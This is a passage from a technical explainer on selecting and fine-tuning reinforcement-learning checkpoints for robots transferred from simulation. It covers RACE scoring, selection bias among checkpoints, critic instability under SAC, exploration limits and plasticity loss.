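RACE then multiplies the scores up to each moment and averages these running products over the recording. Suppose a recording has ten moments and a checkpoint scores 0.2 at one of them and 1 at the rest. The plain average is 0.92 wherever the mistake occurs. With running products, the result is 0.84 if the mistake comes at the ninth moment and 0.36 if it comes at the third. An early mistake counts for more because a robot that made it might never have reached the later situations in the recording.

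Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's actual success rate over 200 attempts. The table shows how often each method, using ten held-out demonstrations, ranked the best checkpoint first, in its top three or in its top five. The last column shows the rank correlation with actual success.

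| Method | Ranked first | In top three | In top five | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44% | 75% | 95% | 0.83 |
| Training loss on held-out demonstrations | 31% | 59% | 75% | 0.52 |
| Distance from experts' range of actions | 25% | 54% | 72% | 0.60 |
| Mean squared error of actions | 0% | 8% | 20% | −0.22 |
| Random choice | 8% | 25% | 42% | 0 |

RACE is more useful for shortlisting checkpoints than for picking the best one. Its lead over ordinary held-out loss is uncertain in this test because the confidence intervals overlap, and held-out loss ranked the checkpoints much better on one task. When the recordings came from another policy's successful attempts instead of demonstrations, RACE's correlation stayed at 0.79, while held-out loss's correlation fell to −0.10.

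Mean squared error did worse than random choice. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues disturbed one policy in two ways that raised its average error by the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task cut success by 4 percentage points. Larger disturbances at a critical moment, when the robot was aligning a lid with a box, cut it by 40 points. RACE's score fell by 1.4% in the first case and 52.7% in the second.

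RACE was also tested on a real robot arm, using ten checkpoints for each of three tasks and two types of policy, with 30 trials per checkpoint. Its rankings agreed with real success, while for one type of policy the two ordinary error measures ranked the checkpoints in nearly the reverse order. But RACE used settings tuned to each task. In simulation, using the same settings for every task lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69, and the lower figure may be closer to what a new user should expect.

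RACE cannot measure whether a policy would recover from a mistake. It would also be harder to apply to a policy trained in simulation, because reinforcement learning may find a good gait that looks nothing like the recorded one. The recordings would also have to come from the target. One could run a few checkpoints there and keep the successful attempts, but the scores might then favour checkpoints that resemble the recorded ones.

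### Trials on the robot

Hardware trials require no assumption about how the target differs, but they are slow. At two minutes each, including resetting the objects, Kim and colleagues' 1,800 trials would take 60 hours in total.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Better Train VLAs*, describe how teams worked with a much smaller testing budget in the REAL-I Challenge, a contest at the robotics conference ICRA 2026. The teams trained policies for a two-armed humanoid from a fixed set of demonstrations. The final tasks were turning over metal parts, passing a bottle from one hand to the other, and scanning parcels. Each team could test on the real robot only a few times a day, so comparing every checkpoint was impractical.

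The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, had about 100 demonstrations from the final site. It removed the shortest and longest 5% from the training data because many contained hesitations or failed starts, and used them to check for overfitting. After each pass through the training data, the team measured the policy's error in predicting the actions in the removed demonstrations, then deployed the checkpoint with the lowest error. RCL-Lab, which came second, used the last checkpoint of every run. The teams' final scores were 71.0 and 69.1 out of 100, but they also used different pretrained models and treated the data differently, so the gap is weak evidence about checkpoint selection. A third team, Deeptouch.ai, got the only full score on a single task in the final with a small policy trained from scratch for about 625,000 steps.

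Wang and colleagues conclude that predicting which checkpoint will do best on a real robot remains an open problem. NUS-CLEAR found prediction error useful for spotting overfitting, but that measure doesn't capture how small mistakes accumulate when the robot acts on its own predictions.

### The luckiest of twenty checkpoints

With few trials per checkpoint, the winner may simply be lucky. Suppose that 20 checkpoints each succeed exactly half the time and that each gets ten trials. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten successes and failures, 45 contain eight successes, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The chance that a given checkpoint scores at least 8 is therefore 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

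1 − (1 − 56/1,024)²⁰ ≈ 0.675.

About two times in three, at least one checkpoint would appear to succeed 80% of the time or more, even though all of them are equally good. The highest score averages 7.9 out of 10.

Running fresh trials of the chosen checkpoint and reporting only those removes the bias, because the new trials played no part in the choice. Pooling them with the original ten brings some of the bias back. With 30 fresh trials, the pooled success rate would average 57% instead of 50%. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle wires and cables, kept the three best checkpoints of each policy using the same trials it reports, so it describes its figures as optimistic.

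Running new trials on the chosen checkpoint corrects the estimate of its success rate but does not improve the choice. Suppose that one of 20 checkpoints has a true success rate of 70% and the others 50%. Running ten trials on each would identify the best one only about 30% of the time. Testing a shortlist of five would allow 40 trials on each for the same total of 200, and would identify the best checkpoint about 90% of the time if it is on the list. A shortlist is therefore worthwhile here if it includes the best checkpoint more than about a third of the time. A random shortlist would include it only a quarter of the time.

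Comparing groups of checkpoints is a better way to find out whether late training does harm. Pooling the ten earliest and the ten latest gives 100 trials per group, and the difference in success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This comparison can reveal a steady decline even when each checkpoint has too few trials to be judged alone.

### A practical procedure

These methods can be combined so that simulation does most of the sorting and the robot is used only at the end:

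1. Train several runs with different random seeds and save checkpoints at regular intervals. Record the environment steps, network updates and clipping parameter ε for each.
2. Test every checkpoint in the source with fresh episodes and no exploration noise. Discard only those that clearly cannot do the task, since a slightly lower source score may go with better transfer.
3. Test the rest in simulators that played no part in training: new draws from the training ranges, proxies beyond those ranges in every plausible direction, and a second physics engine if there is one. Look at the worst scores and the spread as well as the average.
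4. Shortlist about five checkpoints, including the last one from the best run as a comparison.
5. Divide the available robot trials equally among them, leaving some for the final test. Alternate between checkpoints, so that a draining battery or a worn gear affects them all.
6. Run fresh trials of the winner and report that result.

If the last checkpoint scores best, the next run should probably be longer. If middle checkpoints score best in several runs, a shorter run may do as well or better. A single such result is weak evidence, as the one-legged humanoid's scattered scores showed.

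### When stopping early cannot help

Sometimes no checkpoint in the run is good enough, as with the humanoid that Ada and colleagues trained at ε = 0.1, and the training has to change.

Performance in the target may also still be rising. Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of editor on 112 tasks and tested them on 18 others during training:

| Editor | Success on new tasks after 51,250 updates | After 481,250 updates |
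|---|---|---|
| Replaces the action, with a penalty for large changes | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Adds a correction, with a penalty for large changes | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| Adds a correction within fixed limits | 44.2% | 50.0% |

Stopping at the earlier point would have saved computing time by cutting almost 90% of the training, but it would have lowered performance by 1 to 6 percentage points rather than improving transfer.

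When the training tasks are too narrow, adding variety may help more than training for fewer updates. An editor trained on two tasks succeeded 93.5% of the time on those tasks but 1.0% of the time on 18 new ones. The original policy, with no editor, succeeded 23.3% of the time on the new tasks. Training the same kind of editor on 112 tasks raised success on the new tasks to 50.0%.

If a trained policy departs too far from a good starting policy, scaling back the change may work better than returning to an earlier checkpoint. Huang and colleagues halved the corrections made by the three finished editors, without further training, and success on the new tasks rose by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When the corrections were cut to a quarter, two of the three editors did worse than at full strength, so the amount of scaling also has to be chosen with tests outside the source.

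## Further training in the target after a long run in simulation

If a policy will keep training in the target, its initial score there matters less than how well it learns. A fast hopper that tips over when its torso is made heavier may need only a small correction, while a cautious one that stays upright may have to learn a new gait.

In the earlier two-parameter calculation, target return peaked at t = 1.05 of source training and then fell. Suppose an ideal learner continues training in the target, following the exact gradient of target return. Getting the return above −0.01 takes 0.41 units of time from the checkpoint at t = 1.05, 1.14 units from the one at t = 20, and 1.15 units with no source training. The long source run therefore removes nearly all the benefit of training in the simulator, but it does no lasting harm because all three policies end up at the same optimum.

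A real learner has to estimate that gradient from its own experience. Its predictions of return may be wrong in the target, it may explore too little to find anything better, or its network may have become slow to learn.

### A critic that is wrong about the target

Many algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. SAC is a common choice for training on a robot because it can reuse old data. Leaving out its entropy bonus, its critic learns by moving each prediction towards

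r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

As an invented example, suppose a small race car has learned in simulation to brake late before parking. Its critic predicts a return of 80 for braking late and 70 for braking early. On the real floor the tyres slide, and the true values are 40 and 65. Training in the target can then go wrong step by step:

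1. The actor keeps moving towards late braking, because the critic still rates it higher.
2. The car skids into states that rarely came up in simulation, where the critic's predictions are little better than guesses.
3. Each critic update relies on the critic's own prediction for the next state, so a bad guess there also spoils the predictions for the states leading up to it.
4. The actor moves towards whatever the critic overrates in the new states, which takes the car into even less familiar ones.

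Real data should eventually correct the critic, since every overshoot brings less reward than the critic predicted, but the actor may change faster than the critic can learn. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this "downward spiral" on a simulated race car after a mild change in its dynamics. With ordinary SAC, performance fell while the critic came to overestimate returns in a wide range of situations. Most of the critic's errors stayed close to zero when the car was trained with the paper's recommended settings.

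Their analysis shows why the relative speed of the two networks matters. Suppose the critic makes M updates for every actor update, and each leaves a fraction q of the critic's error. The error then distorts the actor's update by at most

β · C · q^M · e,

where β is the actor's learning rate, C is how strongly the actor's update depends on the critic, and e is the critic's error at the start. If q is 0.9, a single critic update leaves 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave 12%. Cutting β from 0.0003 to 0.00001 as well makes the bound more than 200 times smaller. In exchange, the policy changes more slowly.

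The formula assumes that the critic is fairly close to the right answer. It also doesn't include the length of source training. A longer run might increase e by fitting the critic more closely to the wrong physics, or reduce e if the critic was still inaccurate and the two environments are similar.

### More than a hundred runs on real robots

As and colleagues carried out over 100 training runs on three robots. A Franka arm had to pick up a cube using camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a race car had to park at a goal. All three policies solved their tasks in simulation but did worse on the real robots. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its goal. The Go1 did worse partly because the researchers had trained it on a narrow range of speeds. They chose that range because a policy trained on a wider one already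 transferred well.

They then fine-tuned the policies on the robots with SAC, using three random seeds per setting, and compared common defaults with alternatives:

| Common default | Alternative | Result on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Update the actor after every critic update, at the same learning rate | Update the actor once per 20 critic updates, at a lower rate | The default failed to improve any of the three robots; the alternative improved all three |
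| Start updating the networks at once | First collect 1,250 to 5,000 steps with the policy frozen | Avoided a drop in performance on the Go1 and the car; the arm didn't need it |
| Train only on data from the current run | Mix in data from earlier runs, then phase them out | Better performance on all three robots |

Slowing the actor seems to have mattered most, since runs without this change stayed unstable even when they began with a frozen policy. With all the changes, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets.

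Old data help because they keep the critic's training set from changing abruptly. Simulator data can do the same. In another test, the researchers started with equal parts simulated and new data and phased out the simulated data over five episodes, which made learning faster and more stable. Phasing out the simulated data matters because the simulator's physics differ from the target's.

As and colleagues did not vary the length of pretraining, but they did vary the number of network updates per simulation step, from 4 to 128. Performance rose with more updates and then levelled off, though they report this only in simulation. They also pretrained policies for the Go1 robot in either 128 or 8,192 randomised simulators. The two policies scored about the same in simulation, but the one trained in 128 simulators did significantly worse on the robot. This is further evidence for variety in training,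 but it concerns zero-shot transfer, in which the policy gets no further training on the robot.

In their results, the same pretrained policy could improve or collapse depending on the fine-tuning settings, so a collapse during fine-tuning is weak evidence that the source run was too long.

### A policy that explores too little

During fine-tuning, a policy can learn only from what the robot tries. Policies usually become less random as they train in simulation, so a robot running a late checkpoint may keep repeating the solution that worked best in the simulator and never try the one that works in the target.

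*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme case, similar to a combination lock. An episode has H steps, and the policy chooses between two actions at each step. The best policy in the target always chooses the first action. The simulator is accurate until almost the end of the episode, where an error makes the second action look better, so a policy trained in the simulator chooses the second action from the start.

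With H = 20, the agent has to choose the first action 19 times in a row to discover the simulator's error. An agent that acts completely at random does this about once in 524,000 episodes. An agent that follows the policy learned in the simulator but replaces 20% of its actions with random ones chooses the first action only 10% of the time, so it succeeds about once in 10¹⁹ episodes. Exploring from the trained policy is therefore far worse than acting at random. But the agent could easily have learned to reach the end of the sequence in the simulator if training had rewarded it for visiting unfamiliar states.

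Wagenmaker and colleagues generalize this. Let ε_sim be the simulator's error, measured as in the simulation lemma. By a version of that lemma, the simulator's best policy falls short of the best possible real return by at most 2H²ε_sim. If the agent collects data by running this policy with some random actions mixed in, then in some cases the number of episodes needed to reduce the shortfall below a small fixed fraction of ε_sim grows as 2^H.

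Their alternative is to train a set of exploratory policies in the simulator that together cover every kind of state. In the target, the agent follows one of them up to some step and then acts at random, and a learning algorithm uses the resulting data to find a good policy. The random actions are essential, because policies that cover the simulator well may still miss something important in the target. To get within ε of the best return, the number of episodes needed grows only as H¹⁶/ε⁸, provided that

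ε_sim ≤ λ / (64·d·H·A³).

Here A is the number of actions, d is the number of features that describe the dynamics, and λ measures how easily policies in the simulator can reach the least accessible feature. Because the condition does not involve ε, a simulator that meets it can help the agent get arbitrarily close to the best real policy, even if the policy that performs best in the simulator transfers badly.

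The numbers in the theorem are far from practical. With 10 features, 100 steps, two actions and the largest possible λ (0.1), ε_sim has to be below about two in ten million. Even ignoring every other factor, H¹⁶ is larger than 2^H until episodes reach about 109 steps. The result proves that the exponential advantage exists for long enough episodes but doesn't predict how much real training a robot would save. The researchers leave open whether the condition on the simulator is necessary.

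Their experiments use a simpler method, which rewards a group of policies both for doing the task and for behaving differently from one another. The task was to push a puck to the edge of a surface with a real Franka arm. Policies trained in simulation failed at this without further training. Ordinary fine-tuning with SAC, which collected data with the current policy, also failed in all six runs. When 15 exploratory policies collected the data instead, SAC learned the task in all six runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split this complete would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

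The advantage varied by task in tests of transfer from one simulator to another. On a hammering task, ordinary fine-tuning worked but was slower and reached a lower success rate. On a task of touching a hanging ball with a chopstick, the policy trained to solve the task never found the reward, while the exploratory policies touched the ball often enough for SAC to learn from it.

None of these experiments varied the length of source training. An earlier, more random checkpoint of the ordinary policy might also have collected useful data, but nobody tested one.

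### Networks that learn less readily

Plasticity, a network's ability to learn from new experience, can decline during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) illustrates this with an Atari game. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. They then trained a separate network to predict the returns of each saved policy in turn. The network took longer to reduce its error with each new policy, unless they reset its weights.

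In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents collected jewels in a small grid world over several rounds of training. Starting a round with an already trained network hindered learning even when the new data came from the same distribution as the old.

Primacy bias is a related problem, in which an agent overfits its earliest experience and learns poorly from what comes later. A policy pretrained in simulation may be especially prone to it, because all its early experience is simulated.

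It is unclear how much either problem affects robots. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) suggests that plasticity loss may not be what limits performance in many settings, including the relatively small environments that researchers often use as benchmarks, but that it will probably matter more on complex tasks. Plasticity loss is also easy to misdiagnose, since an agent that has stopped improving may simply be exploring too little. The algorithm may matter too. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods with a replay buffer are typically more sensitive to changing environments than PPO. Robot fine-tuning often relies on replay-buffer methods because they need less data.

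In *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?*, Gutstein, Lance and Shakkottai (2021) compared source training lengths in image classification. They trained networks to recognise living things and saved a copy every ten passes through the data, up to 200. After replacing each copy's output layer, they trained the copy on non-living things, with only ten images per class. The copies that learned the new task best were saved before source accuracy peaked.

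They then had the networks relearn the original classes from ten images each. Networks taken from the peak of source training did worse than networks with no earlier training. The researchers conclude that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn, because networks that had only become too specialised should have relearned the same task easily.

The effect shrank when the networks had 50 or 250 images per class for the new task, and it almost disappeared with a smaller source dataset. This is only an analogy for robots. An image classifier is given the correct labels during training whatever it predicts, but a robot's policy determines what data it collects, and a critic's errors can make those data worse.

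### Varying the length of source training

The closest counterpart in deep reinforcement learning uses Atari games. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong, replaced their output layers, and continued training on another of the three games. After 10 million steps on the first game, DQN agents often did better on the second than agents with no earlier training. The clear exception was Pong after Space Invaders, where earlier training halved their score from 11.8 to 5.9. PPO agents mostly gained nothing or did worse. After 200 million steps on the first game, transfer was neutral or negative.

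Plasticity loss would produce this result, and the researchers suspect it as the cause, but they did not test for it. A new game also changes the images, rules and rewards, whereas a robot usually keeps the same task under different physics. An agent that has specialised in Space Invaders for 200 million steps may have learned less that is useful for Pong.

Longer source training did help in simulated robot soccer. Players first learned to keep the ball with three players against two, then with four against three. Without practice at the easier game, they needed about 31 hours of simulated play to reach a set standard at the harder one. With 1,000 episodes of practice they needed 17 hours, and with 6,000 they needed under 9. These players estimated values with a simple table-like method. For players that used neural networks, the benefit levelled off, at about 17 hours after either 1,000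 or 3,000 episodes. Again, the change was in the number of players rather than in the physics.

Long source training does not always prevent later learning in deep networks either. Rusu and colleagues also trained Atari agents for up to 200 million steps on the basic version of a game, then fine-tuned them for another 10 million steps on a variant. This produced positive transfer in most cases. The changes were much smaller than a switch from Space Invaders to Pong, which may explain the better result. Without agents from shorter source runs, we can't tell whether stopping earlier would have helped more.

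Some researchers already limit simulator training for this reason. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a small electricity network, first by imitation, then with PPO in an approximate simulator, and finally in a more accurate simulation that stood in for the real network. They warn that too many episodes in the approximate simulator could impede the final stage, and they recommend 2,000 to 4,000 based on unpublished preliminary tests. In their published comparison, averaged over ten runs, 3,000 episodes worked better than none at both the start and the end of the final stage.

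Changing how the source run learns may be an alternative to shortening it. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) penalised large weights and randomly switched off parts of the network during source training, two standard ways to limit overfitting. Fine-tuning on variants of the same Atari games then needed less data.

No published experiment appears to have taken checkpoints from different stages of one source run, fine-tuned each on the same task under changed physics, and compared how quickly they learn. This would require only two simulators and several training runs. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new critic, with more random actions, and with some layers reset would help show which mechanism caused any difference.
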